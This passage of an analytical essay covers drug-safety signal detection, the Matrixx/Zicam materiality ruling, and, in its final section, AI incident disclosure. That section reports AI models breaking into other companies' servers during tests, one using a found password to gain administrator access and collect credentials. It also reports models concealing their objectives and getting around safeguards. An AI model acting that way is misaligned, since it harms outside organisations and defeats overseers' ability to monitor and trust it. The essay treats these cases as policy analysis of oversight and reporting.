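Evans and colleagues tried the threshold on the UK's Yellow Card database, to which British doctors send reports of suspected side effects. They chose the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports and looked back at 1996 to 1998. The threshold flagged 481 combinations of drug and reaction. After further evaluation, 70% were reactions already known, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 82, needed more investigation.

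Flagging known reactions gave doctors no new information, but it is decent evidence that the method picks up real effects. The remaining 82 or so flags come to five or six per drug over three years, which a regulator could manage. The result is weaker evidence about drugs with few reports, because the study included only those with the most. The number of flags also doesn't show how many real reactions the threshold missed.

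The threshold is still commonly used. Cutroneo and colleagues list it among the most frequently used, and *Metformin-associated diarrhea in FAERS* calls it the conventional test for a PRR.

The choice of threshold affects performance more than the choice between the PRR, the ROR and the IC, according to the European Medicines Agency. As with any reporting trigger, a low threshold produces more false leads, and a high one delays the detection of real reactions or misses them.

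In its guideline, the agency also prefers to limit false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio. A drug that raises the risk of a harm by 50% may never produce a high ratio, however many reports arrive, so a high threshold for the ratio could prevent it from ever being flagged. Requiring a minimum number of reports usually only delays the flag until enough have come in.

A contaminated batch or a new pattern of abuse may cause a sudden rise in reports about a drug that has been on sale for years, rather than a steady excess. The guideline therefore suggests tracking changes in the number of reports over time, although it notes that researchers have done little to test how well this works.

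### From a statistical flag to a warning

In 2025, the European system generated 14,555 monitoring reports on 2,799 active substances, some monthly and others every three or six months. Assessors at the European Medicines Agency and the national regulators screen these for combinations of drug and reaction worth investigating. They also use medical journals and warnings from regulators elsewhere.

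The next step is validation, in which the assessors decide whether the evidence of a new or changed link justifies further analysis. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) tells them to check first whether the product information already lists the reaction. They then remove duplicate reports and read the individual cases, looking for other possible causes and for the kinds of evidence that sponsors also use in trials, such as harm soon after a dose.

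A designated assessor then has 30 days to decide whether the signal should go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, the EU's expert committee on drug safety. If so, the signal is called "confirmed", which does not mean that the drug caused the harm.

Regulators rank signals throughout this process. They consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many patients take the drug, whether those patients include vulnerable groups, and what would happen if people stopped treatment. Possible liver failure from a popular painkiller would therefore rank above a rash from a cancer drug that few patients take.

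The committee may then ask the drug's maker for more data. The maker usually has two months to reply, and the committee takes another 60 days to assess the answer, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026). The committee can recommend a new warning, a further study or a formal review of the drug, or decide that ordinary monitoring is enough. Regulators may restrict a drug before the assessment is complete if waiting would be dangerous.

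Very few potential signals get that far. The European Medicines Agency's own staff reviewed 1,201 in 2025, about 68% of which came from screening EudraVigilance. The outcomes were as follows.

| Outcome of the agency's review, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
| Review still under way | 175 | 14.6% |
| Went to the expert committee | 33 | 2.7% |

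Excluding unfinished reviews, about 3.2% reached the committee. Assessors also close a signal when the label already covers the reaction, so the rest were not necessarily false alarms.

National regulators contributed another 27 confirmed signals, so the committee considered 60 in total. By the end of the year, 26 had led to changes in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, 21 were still under assessment, and one had led to a formal review. The label changes ranged from eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib to circulatory shock with the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. The formal review concerned a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, after elderly people were hospitalised following vaccination. Reports in EudraVigilance were central to that case.

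Drug companies found much less. In a pilot from February 2018 to December 2025, companies monitored EudraVigilance for selected drugs and notified regulators of possible signals. Regulators considered 13 of the 61 notifications valid and confirmed one. The yield may have been low partly because regulators were searching the same database and could have found the clearest signals first. The EU has since ended the pilot and no longer requires separate notifications of ordinary validated signals. Companies must still tell regulators about urgent safety issues, and the agency's guidance gives them three working days to do so.

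### What the reports leave out

Most side effects are never reported to regulators. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions reported with the number found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In some studies of general practice, doctors reported serious reactions more often than other reactions, but the median under-reporting rate for serious reactions was still 80%.

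Disproportionality can still be detected if doctors under-report everything equally. In the liver failure example, halving every count leaves 6 cases among 300 reports on the new drug and 500 among 100,000 on the others, and the PRR is still 4.0. But reaching the threshold of three cases takes longer, so under-reporting still delays the flag.

Uneven under-reporting does distort the ratio. If doctors stopped reporting half the liver failures on the new drug but reported everything else as before, there would be 6 cases among 594 reports and the PRR would fall to 2.0. *Rethinking drug safety signal detection and causality assessment* (Chhikara and Hammad, 2025) argues that people with poor access to health care or little trust in it may report fewer reactions, which can make a drug look safer for them than it is. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure the effect, but the mechanism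 is plausible.

Publicity has the opposite effect. If a newspaper story prompts doctors to report 12 old cases of liver failure that they had ignored, the new drug will have 24 cases among 612 reports. Its PRR will rise from 4.0 to 7.8 even though nobody else has fallen ill. Publicity about one drug can also increase reports about similar drugs. After cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that could cause severe muscle breakdown, was withdrawn, reports of the same problem increased for other statins. Cutroneo and colleagues cite this case but add that recent studies have found that publicity affects signal detection less than researchers once thought. Analysts can check for this effect by comparing reports from before and after the story.

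A third distortion, masking, arises because every drug is part of the comparison for every other drug. Suppose the database gains 3,000 reports of liver failure about an old drug already well known for it. The share of liver failure among all other drugs rises from 0.5% to almost 2%, and the new drug's PRR drops from 4.0 to about 1.0. The new drug is no longer flagged, although it is as dangerous as before. Analysts can restore the flag by removing the old drug from the comparison, but only if they suspect masking.

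Many reports of one side effect can also hide a drug's other dangers. If doctors sent another 1,800 reports of nausea from the new drug, the 12 liver failures would make up only 0.5% of its 2,400 reports, the same share as for other drugs. This is a concern for chemotherapy drugs, which produce many reports of nausea and vomiting.

Duplicates can inflate a count because a patient, a doctor and a drug company may all report the same case. The European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025.

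The most basic missing information is exposure, or how much people have used the drug. Twelve liver failures among 10,000 patients would be a serious problem, at more than one in every 1,000. Among 10 million patients, 12 would be about one in a million and might be fewer than expected without the drug. The PRR would be 4.0 in both cases, so disproportionality cannot reliably show that one drug is safer than another.

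### Repeated looks at growing data

Regulators test their data repeatedly as reports arrive, which makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when used once on a harmless drug. If an analyst repeats the test every month, random variation could push the result over the threshold in any of those months, and one crossing is enough to raise an alarm.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated that the probability of at least one false alarm rises from 5% with one look at the data to about 19% with 10 evenly spaced looks, about 25% with 20 and about 32% with 50. It would approach 100% if the looks continued indefinitely. The probability rises more slowly than it would if each look used entirely new data, because successive looks share most of their data and so tend to agree.

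In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a solution called the sequential probability ratio test. It keeps a running score of how much better one explanation fits the data than another. For a drug, the two explanations might be that it doubles the risk and that it has no effect on the risk. The test raises an alarm only when the score reaches a limit set to account for repeated looks at the data.

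The analyst has to choose in advance what size of increase to test for, and a bad choice can hide a danger. If a drug raises the risk by 20% and the test looks for a doubling, the data will fit "no increase" better than "doubling", and the score will tend to move away from an alarm.

The maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Kulldorff and colleagues described in a 2011 paper of that name, removes this choice. At each look, it uses whatever increase best fits the data so far. If investigators have observed *c* events and expected *μ*, the best-fitting increase is simply *c*/*μ*, and the score is:

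Score = *c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

The score is zero if there have been no more events than expected. Choosing the best-fitting increase every time makes high scores easier to obtain, so the test needs a higher limit. Before they begin, the investigators choose the number of expected events at which they will stop and the overall probability of a false alarm they will accept. They then calculate the limit so that a harmless product would have only that probability of ever reaching it. If surveillance stops at 10 expected events and the accepted probability is 5%, the limit is about 3.47.

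Suppose investigators expected four events by now. If they checked the data only once, nine events would be significant at the 5% level. Under the sequential test, nine events score 2.3 and ten score 3.2, which are both too low to trigger an alarm. The eleventh event raises the score to 4.1 and triggers it. The sequential test requires two more events than the single check because it lets investigators check the data as often as they like.

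The test depends on a good estimate of the expected number. If the investigators had expected three events instead of four, the same nine would have scored 3.9 and raised an alarm. The 5% limit applies to one product and one harm, so a programme that monitors a safe vaccine for 20 unrelated harms should expect about one false alarm.

Voluntary reports from doctors seldom provide a reliable expected number, because nobody knows how many people took the drug. The test works better with medical records. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has used it in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the records of several health-care organisations and so includes people who were vaccinated and stayed well.

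### RotaShield and Vioxx

Two American cases from the same period show which dangers voluntary reports can reveal. On 31 August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 given a placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the package insert mentioned the condition and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring.

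By 7 July 1999, the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. The CDC described them that month in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Thirteen of the infants fell ill after their first dose, and 12 fell ill within a week of a dose.

Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by the start of June. At the usual rate of 51 hospital admissions per 100,000 infants a year, the CDC expected 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose by coincidence alone, and it had reports of only 11. But the system received only some of the cases that occurred, so the true number could have been much higher. Coincidental cases should also have been spread over the weeks after vaccination, but the reported cases were concentrated in the first week. Early data from California and Minnesota also suggested that the vaccine increased the risk.

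On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing use of the vaccine, less than 11 months after the FDA had licensed it. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. In *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (2001), Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues later compared 429 infants who had had the condition with 1,763 who had not. They found that the risk was about 22 times as high three to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants.

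The FDA approved Merck's arthritis painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. The drug caused heart attacks, but people old enough to need an arthritis drug often have heart attacks anyway. A doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug or report the case.

The first strong evidence came from a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in November 2000. Twenty people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The published article included only 17 of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the people taking it. Because there was no placebo group, the trial alone could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The FDA added information about cardiovascular risk to the label in April 2002, but Vioxx remained on sale.

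A later trial did use a placebo, and enrolled 2,586 people to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 people taking Vioxx had serious events caused by blood clots, such as heart attacks and strokes, compared with 26 taking the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 people a year. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

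Those rates explain why individual doctors did not notice. The extra risk on Vioxx was about seven events per 1,000 people a year, so a doctor with 20 such patients would have seen one extra event about every seven years. That was more than 30 times RotaShield's extra risk per vaccinated infant, but RotaShield's was easier to see because intussusception is rare and the cases closely followed a dose.

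Disproportionality is also weak in a case like Vioxx. Many of the other drugs in the database are for older people, so heart attacks are already common in the comparison reports. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend using medical-record databases to study cardiovascular events and cancers, and voluntary reports to study conditions that are rare but often caused by drugs.

Medical records did show the danger of Vioxx. Graham and colleagues (2005), in *The Lancet*, examined the records of 1.4 million people in California who had taken Vioxx or similar painkillers. They found a higher risk of serious heart disease with Vioxx than with celecoxib, a competing drug, especially at high doses. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

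## What happened when the two tests met in court?

Matrixx Initiatives, a drug company, had received reports that people lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, Zicam. The company argued that it didn't have to tell investors about these reports because they could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*.

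### The Zicam reports

Zicam, best known as a nasal spray and a gel containing zinc, went on sale in 1999 and came to provide about 70% of Matrixx's sales. In December 1999, the neurological director of a smell and taste research foundation told the company that Zicam might have caused a cluster of his patients to lose their sense of smell. Colds can also cause loss of smell, but at least one of these patients had not had one. Matrixx declined his offer to run a clinical study, according to Mocsary (2014), in *Statistically Insignificant Deaths*.

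In September 2002 a Matrixx vice president phoned Miriam Linschoten, a researcher at the University of Colorado, about a complaint from one of her patients. He said that other customers had made similar complaints and that Matrixx had not studied the question. She told him about earlier research linking zinc to loss of smell. A year later Matrixx learned that her colleague Bruce Jafek was about to present 10 or 11 cases at a medical conference. Matrixx refused to let the presenters use its name or Zicam's, and they removed both. By early February 2004, nine users had filed four lawsuits.

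Matrixx told investors a more cheerful story. It forecast that revenue would grow by more than 50%, and later by 80%. Its November 2003 quarterly report warned that product liability claims could be expensive, but did not mention that a customer had already sued. Brecher (2012), in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, traces what happened to the share price when the news came out:

| Date in 2004 | Event | Share price |
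|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Dow Jones reports on the FDA's scrutiny of Zicam and the lawsuits | Falls from $13.55 to $11.97 |
| 3 February | Matrixx has called the claims "completely unfounded and misleading" | Back to $13.40 |
| 6 February | The television programme *Good Morning America* reports Jafek's findings | Falls by about a quarter, to $9.94 |

On 19 February Matrixx conceded that there was not enough scientific evidence to tell whether Zicam's active ingredient affected the sense of smell. It had based its denials on two clinical trials that recorded no cases of smell loss, but the trials had only 213 and 80 participants, some of whom took a placebo. Even if all 293 had taken zinc, a true rate of about one in 100 could still have produced no cases.

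Investors who had bought Matrixx shares between October and February sued for fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide only whether their complaint could proceed, so it assumed their allegations were true and did not decide whether Matrixx had committed fraud.

### The argument for a significance rule

Matrixx had precedents on its side. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that Carter-Wallace, which knew of ten deaths, did not have to tell investors about isolated reports of illness among users of its epilepsy drug until the reports provided statistically significant evidence. Two other appeals courts later took the same approach, one in a case about the diet drug combination fen-phen. A trial judge applied this rule to Matrixx and dismissed the investors' complaint, but a fourth appeals court revived it.

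One of the two premises of Matrixx's argument was that statistical significance is "the only reliable indication of causation", a phrase Stanford Law School quotes from the opinion. Matrixx pointed out that the reports were anecdotes, some of them second-hand, and that the patients' colds could have been the cause. The reports also didn't show how often Zicam users lost their sense of smell, or whether that rate was higher than the baseline among people with colds. A drug-safety assessor would raise much the same objections.

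The U.S. Supreme Court answered that medical experts often infer a cause without statistically significant data. Such data may be unavailable because a trial would be unethical. The FDA also weighs other evidence, such as the timing of the harm and a plausible biological mechanism.

The other premise was that reports cannot matter to a reasonable investor unless they reliably show causation. The Court replied that doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence, so "it stands to reason that in certain cases reasonable investors would as well" (quoted by the law firm Proskauer). The FDA, for example, can require a warning label before anyone has proved that the drug caused harm. The Court also reasoned that customers would probably not risk their sense of smell to relieve a cold when they could buy many other remedies.

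This second premise was much weaker than the first. Investors could have lost money even if Zicam were harmless, because lawsuits are expensive and frightened customers buy something else. David Kaye, a legal scholar who specialises in scientific evidence, makes a similar point in *Trapped in the Matrixx* (Bloomberg Law, 2011).

Kaye also thinks the company had a better argument than the one the Court rejected. At the hearing, its lawyer conceded that investors could sue without statistically significant data if other evidence pointed to a cause. The remaining dispute was over cases in which the investors' only evidence was a number of reports that chance could explain. Kaye would reject a significance rule in those cases too, because the result depends on which comparison group the statistician chooses.

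A hypothetical calculation shows how much that choice matters. Suppose a million people used Zicam and 12 reported losing their sense of smell. If one in 100,000 comparable people would have reported the same problem without Zicam, we would expect 10 reports, and chance would produce 12 or more about 30% of the time. If the baseline rate were one in 500,000, we would expect two reports, and chance would produce 12 or more about once in 700,000 tries.

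### What "something more" means

The ruling does not require companies to disclose every adverse event report. The Court held that the mere existence of reports is not enough, because people fall ill after taking a drug for many reasons. The Court required "something more", which can come from the reports' "source, content, and context".

In this case, the source was three medical professionals who had each seen the problem in their own patients. The content included accounts of patients who felt severe burning in the nose and then lost their sense of smell, a sequence that makes coincidence less likely. The context included earlier research on zinc, Matrixx's failure to do its own research, and its dependence on one product. The same dozen reports would probably have been immaterial to a company that earned 1% of its revenue from Zicam.

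The investors' case also depended on Matrixx's own statements, because a company has no general duty to disclose material facts. The Court noted that companies can limit what they must disclose by "controlling what they say to the market". The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests that Matrixx may have meant only that nobody had established a link, but the Court understood its denial to mean that studies had ruled one out. If Matrixx had admitted in January that the evidence was inconclusive, the investors would have had a much weaker case.

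### The statistics brief and the ruling's critics

Nine outside briefs supported Matrixx and five supported the investors. One of the five came from Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak, economists who signed as "statistics experts". They reasonably argued that a 5% threshold is too strict when the possible harm is serious, but their support for this point contained a mistake.

The brief misinterpreted the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. It took a p-value of 0.09 to mean that the odds are 10 to 1 that the effect is real. *The Transposition Fallacy in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (for-sci-law, 2011) explains that this confuses the probability of the evidence assuming no effect with the probability of no effect given the evidence.

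Kaye illustrates the difference with a bag of 100 coins. One coin has tails on both sides, and each of the other 99 lands on tails 30% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it twice and gets two tails. One of the 99 would do this 9% of the time, so the p-value is 0.09, and the brief's method would give odds of 10 to 1 that the coin is the double-tailed one. But the person was far more likely to draw one of the 99 in the first place:

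One of the 99, then two tails: 0.99 × 0.09 = 8.91%

Double-tailed coin, then two tails: 0.01 × 1 = 1%

The odds are therefore about 9 to 1 against the double-tailed coin. Similarly, even with a small p-value, a drug may still be unlikely to cause a side effect if there was little reason to suspect it beforehand.

*"Statistical Significance" and the US Supreme Court* (2011), a statement on McCloskey's website, acknowledges that the opinion did not quote the brief but says the two economists' view is now "the rule of law". That overstates the holding, which covers only materiality. The Court expressly declined to define reliable evidence of causation, and Error Statistics' *Interstitial Doubts About the Matrixx* (2012) points out that causation was never at issue.

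Other critics object that "something more" is vague. In *'Matrixx,' Materiality and Statistical Significance*, Summers and Newman (2016) call the Court's analysis "disappointingly opaque", given that drug companies receive hundreds of thousands of adverse event reports a year. Brecher expects uncertain companies to disclose too much, which would make it harder for investors to find what matters.

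Mocsary has the opposite complaint, that the ruling still lets companies withhold too much. He would make them disclose every report as it arrives and let doctors and professional investors judge its importance. His own experience suggests that the reports would be hard to use. When he asked the FDA for 800 reports that Matrixx had withheld, he received a messy file of 3,284 that didn't identify the 800. Better data would help, but FDA officials found only 14% of a sample of urgent cancer-trial reports informative, and investors would probably do no better with raw reports.

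### A securities ruling in injury cases

Some lower courts have applied *Matrixx* well outside securities law. In 2012, the manufacturer of Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, faced claims that the drug had injured its users. The manufacturer challenged the plaintiffs' expert witnesses because some of the studies they relied on were not statistically significant. The court cited *Matrixx* and rejected the challenge. Within two weeks, a decision in litigation over the diet drug fenfluramine had used *Matrixx* in a similar way, according to Schachtman Law's *The Matrixx Motion in U.S. v. Harkonen* (2012), which criticises both decisions.

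The criticism seems right to me. An investor can reasonably sell shares because a drug might be dangerous, but a court that orders compensation for an injury has to decide whether the drug probably caused it. Statistical significance isn't essential to that decision either, but a court still needs some way to judge whether chance explains the studies' results.

The US government filed a brief in *Matrixx* that supported the investors and played down the need for statistical significance in showing causation. It was also prosecuting W. Scott Harkonen over his claims about a drug. After his trial, Harkonen argued that the government should have disclosed the brief to him because it would have helped his defence.

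### How the tests differ

Materiality depends on whether a fact would matter significantly to a decision, while a statistical test assesses how easily chance could explain a pattern, so a fact can pass either test and fail the other. The Zicam reports could be material in 2003 without proof of a statistical pattern. Conversely, if headaches affected 10.1% of a million people taking a drug and 10% of a million taking a placebo, the difference would be statistically significant, but few investors would care.

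| | Materiality | Signal detection |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Would this fact significantly change what a reasonable investor knows? | Do the reports suggest a link that chance does not easily explain? |
| Unit judged | A fact, or several related facts, in context | A group of reports about one product and one harm |
| Who decides | The company first, then possibly a regulator, judge or jury | Mainly the regulator's assessors |
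| When the clock starts | For a cyberattack, when the company decides it is material; the anti-fraud rule has no reporting clock | For an urgent report on a marketed drug, when the company receives it; for a pattern, only after assessors validate the signal |
| Typical error | Dismissing an early warning, or condemning that choice with hindsight | Flagging a coincidence, or missing a harm that is already common |
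| How to game it | Say little, avoid investigating, or put off the decision | Withhold reports, run small studies, or choose a favourable comparison group |

Drug regulators do not rely on statistical significance alone, and can act on a single case of a condition that drugs usually cause. The rule Matrixx wanted was therefore stricter than the practice in drug safety, the field it came from, and the Court used that practice as evidence against the rule.

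A significance rule would also have rewarded companies for learning less, because a study that never takes place cannot produce a significant result. Mocsary's main example is Merck, the maker of Vioxx. In 1997, while planning a study of the drug's effects on the stomach, a Merck scientist suggested excluding patients at high risk of heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". Merck proposed a study excluding patients with a history of heart problems, then cancelled it. Its employees had innocent explanations for these discussions, including a belief that the comparison drugs protected the heart, but the incentive exists whatever Merck's motives were.

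Companies can also present a non-significant result as reassurance. In 2006 Merck followed up patients a year after they had stopped taking Vioxx and found that their risk of cardiovascular problems was 64% higher than in patients who had taken a placebo. The p-value was 0.115, and Merck began its press release by saying that the difference was not statistically significant. A careful reader would have concluded that the study was too small to rule out a serious risk.

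By June 2009 the FDA had more than 130 reports of people losing their sense of smell after using Zicam, but only a few for other widely used nasal cold remedies. This comparison was a rough version of disproportionality analysis, although the FDA also relied on published research about zinc. It warned consumers to stop using the nasal products, and Matrixx withdrew them the same day, more than five years after the television report.

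That delay is not a fair measure of how quickly signal detection can work. Brecher notes that during the period covered by the lawsuit, companies did not have to report serious side effects of over-the-counter homeopathic drugs, such as Zicam, to the FDA. By the time the agency acted, it had learned that Matrixx had about 800 additional reports, roughly six times as many as the FDA had received.

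## Could a materiality test catch small alignment failures?

The Zicam ruling allows weak evidence to be material, which could support early reports of small AI failures. But the Zicam reports mattered to investors largely because Matrixx earned about 70% of its sales from that one product. An AI model could endanger people outside the company that built it without costing shareholders much. Whether a materiality test would catch such a failure therefore depends on whose decisions the report should inform.

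### Material to whom?

In May 2026, Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' servers during a test conducted by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes this to an apparent configuration error and writes that the models reportedly took no information. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The Greek news site ENIKOS reports in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) that Google reached this view because the affected companies had suffered no damage. The public learned of the break-ins from the *Wall Street Journal* in September.

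Shares in Google's parent company did not move after news of the three break-ins, according to Holloway (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved*. The article appeared within days of the news, so it is thin evidence, but the result is unsurprising because three harmless break-ins hardly change Google's future earnings. A safety regulator could have learned more from them. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins in July, so a case at Google would have suggested that the problem was not limited to those two companies.

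The largest developers are also so valuable that even a disaster may do little damage relative to their value. California's AI law treats property damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, and $1 billion is less than 0.06% of that. Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation could cost shareholders far more, but mostly after the public found out about the event, so a near miss that stays secret may cost them nothing.

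### The case for using securities disclosure

In October 2025 the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, published a proposal to use the securities system anyway. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the SEC add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on Item 1.05 for cyberattacks. Companies would also describe in each annual report how they use AI, who oversees it, what could go wrong and which outside suppliers they depend on.

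They mainly argue that courts, boards and investors already understand materiality, and that investors can punish poor risk management by charging a company more for capital. They prefer a materiality test to rules based on a model's technical capabilities because a company would report what its AI did to the business.

They also found that companies seldom volunteer bad news about AI. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and used a language model to classify those with enough text by tone. Of these, 4,952 were labelled positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Most concerned commercial agreements or financial results, and safety rarely came up. This is good evidence of what companies like to announce, but not of how many material failures they left out.

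The proposed trigger is a poor fit for small alignment failures. A company would report an AI failure that had "a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". The examples include a model that misprices loans and an outage that interrupts a service. An agent that switched off a log for an hour would probably have no such effect. The word "compliance" might cover some safety failures, but only if another law already prohibited them.

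A more promising part of the proposal would have companies watch for warning signs that should prompt their lawyers to consider a filing, such as a statistically significant change in how often a model produces harmful outputs or users get past its safeguards. Strauss and colleagues would not let these indicators decide whether an event is material, so a company could not use a lack of statistical significance as an excuse for silence, as Matrixx tried to do. A developer could easily add the rate at which its agents interfere with monitoring, but the lawyers would still be judging what matters to investors.

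Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal would also miss developers that stay private. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time. Before 2012, a large company generally had to start reporting publicly once it had 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited", a status based mainly on wealth or income. Employees paid in shares don't count, and an investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind such vehicles and requiring a company to register once it has raised, for example, $1 billion privately.

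A stock market listing wouldn't solve the problem of self-assessment, however. Google is part of a listed company, and it decided for itself that its models' break-ins did not need disclosing.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share offering. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The prospectus includes the break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic repeated that it had found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight.

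The general warnings go further than that finding. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The models write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its safety research, so misaligned behaviour by them could undermine that work. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

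This disclosure is more candid than a sceptic of securities disclosure might expect. But Anthropic had already published the four break-ins, and the prospectus presents such risks as threats to the company's reputation, business and finances. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic treats alignment problems mostly as prosaic and plays down the danger. The important passages are also easy to miss. Mills reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The U.S. Supreme Court feared that trivial information would overwhelm readers, but too much important information can also overwhelm them.

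Broad warnings may make later failures less material. Once investors know that Claude sometimes conceals its behaviour, Anthropic could argue that one more instance adds little to the total mix of information. A regulator could disagree if the new instance involved a more capable model or a more important task.

Anthropic could replace some of these general warnings with specific events in its first annual report as a listed company, due in 2027. Item 1.05 will probably not require it to report break-ins by its models sooner, because the item covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or information, and the systems Claude entered belonged to other organisations.

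### A test for regulators

A law could keep the structure of the securities test but replace the reasonable investor with a competent safety regulator. A failure would be material if there was a substantial likelihood that learning of it would significantly change the regulator's view of the risk to the public, given everything else the regulator knew. Harm would count as evidence of risk, but a failure could be reportable without it. Google's argument that nobody suffered damage would therefore not be enough to show that a failure was immaterial.

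The total mix would also be different. Investors in a listed company have its accounts, its past filings and the work of analysts. Regulators often know very little about a model that a developer uses only internally, so even a modest fact about it could change their view. But a regulator may also have heard about the same failure from three competitors. The developer can't see those reports, so it might wrongly dismiss its own case as a quirk.

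Arnold and Llerena propose a similar rule that would require reports of the information "most likely to update the government or public's understanding of risks". They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but reports would no longer be limited to those cases.

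Their rule is broader than a materiality test for failures. If a model designed a dangerous pathogen exactly as its developer had instructed, nothing would have failed, but the government would learn a lot about the model's capabilities. The rule is also less definite, because developers could use "most likely" to rank ten events, but not to decide whether a single event is important enough to report. "Significantly change" at least describes a threshold, though a vague one.

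Arnold and Llerena also expect some kinds of events to become less important to report as people understand them better. This follows from the total mix, because the fiftieth example of a well-known trick is less informative than the first. But a familiar failure can still be dangerous. If a developer stopped reporting a trick because everyone knew about it, a regulator could miss a sudden increase in its use.

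Anthropic's risk ratings give a rough idea of what might count as a significant change. According to a report on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also said it had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. A law could treat any event that contributed to a rating change as material. But developers write their own rating scales, and a company with broad categories would rarely have to report a change.

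### How weak evidence adds up

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how several small events can change a regulator's view when one would not. To use invented numbers, suppose a regulator thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a model systematically conceals things from its developer. Suppose also that any observed concealment is 20 times more likely if the model does this than if it doesn't.

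It is easiest to calculate with odds. A chance of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and each concealment multiplies the first number by 20:

After one event: 20 to 999, or 20 / (20 + 999) ≈ 2%

After three events: 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 to 999, or 8,000 / (8,000 + 999) ≈ 89%

The result assumes that the three events are independent, meaning that each supplies new evidence even when the regulator knows about the others. Three concealments in response to one badly worded instruction may have a single cause, and then the second and third add no evidence. Copies of the same model raise a similar problem. The table includes an intermediate case in which each event after the first is only twice as likely if the model systematically conceals things as it is if the model does not.

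| Concealments observed | Fully independent | Later events count for less | All from one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 7.4% | 2.0% |

A developer can also miss a pattern by judging each event separately. If it assesses each of three concealments starting from the original 0.1%, it will reach 2% each time and may dismiss all three. Accountants made a comparable mistake when they tested only the current year's error. A public-safety test would need to require developers to judge each new event together with earlier ones, including those they had decided not to report.

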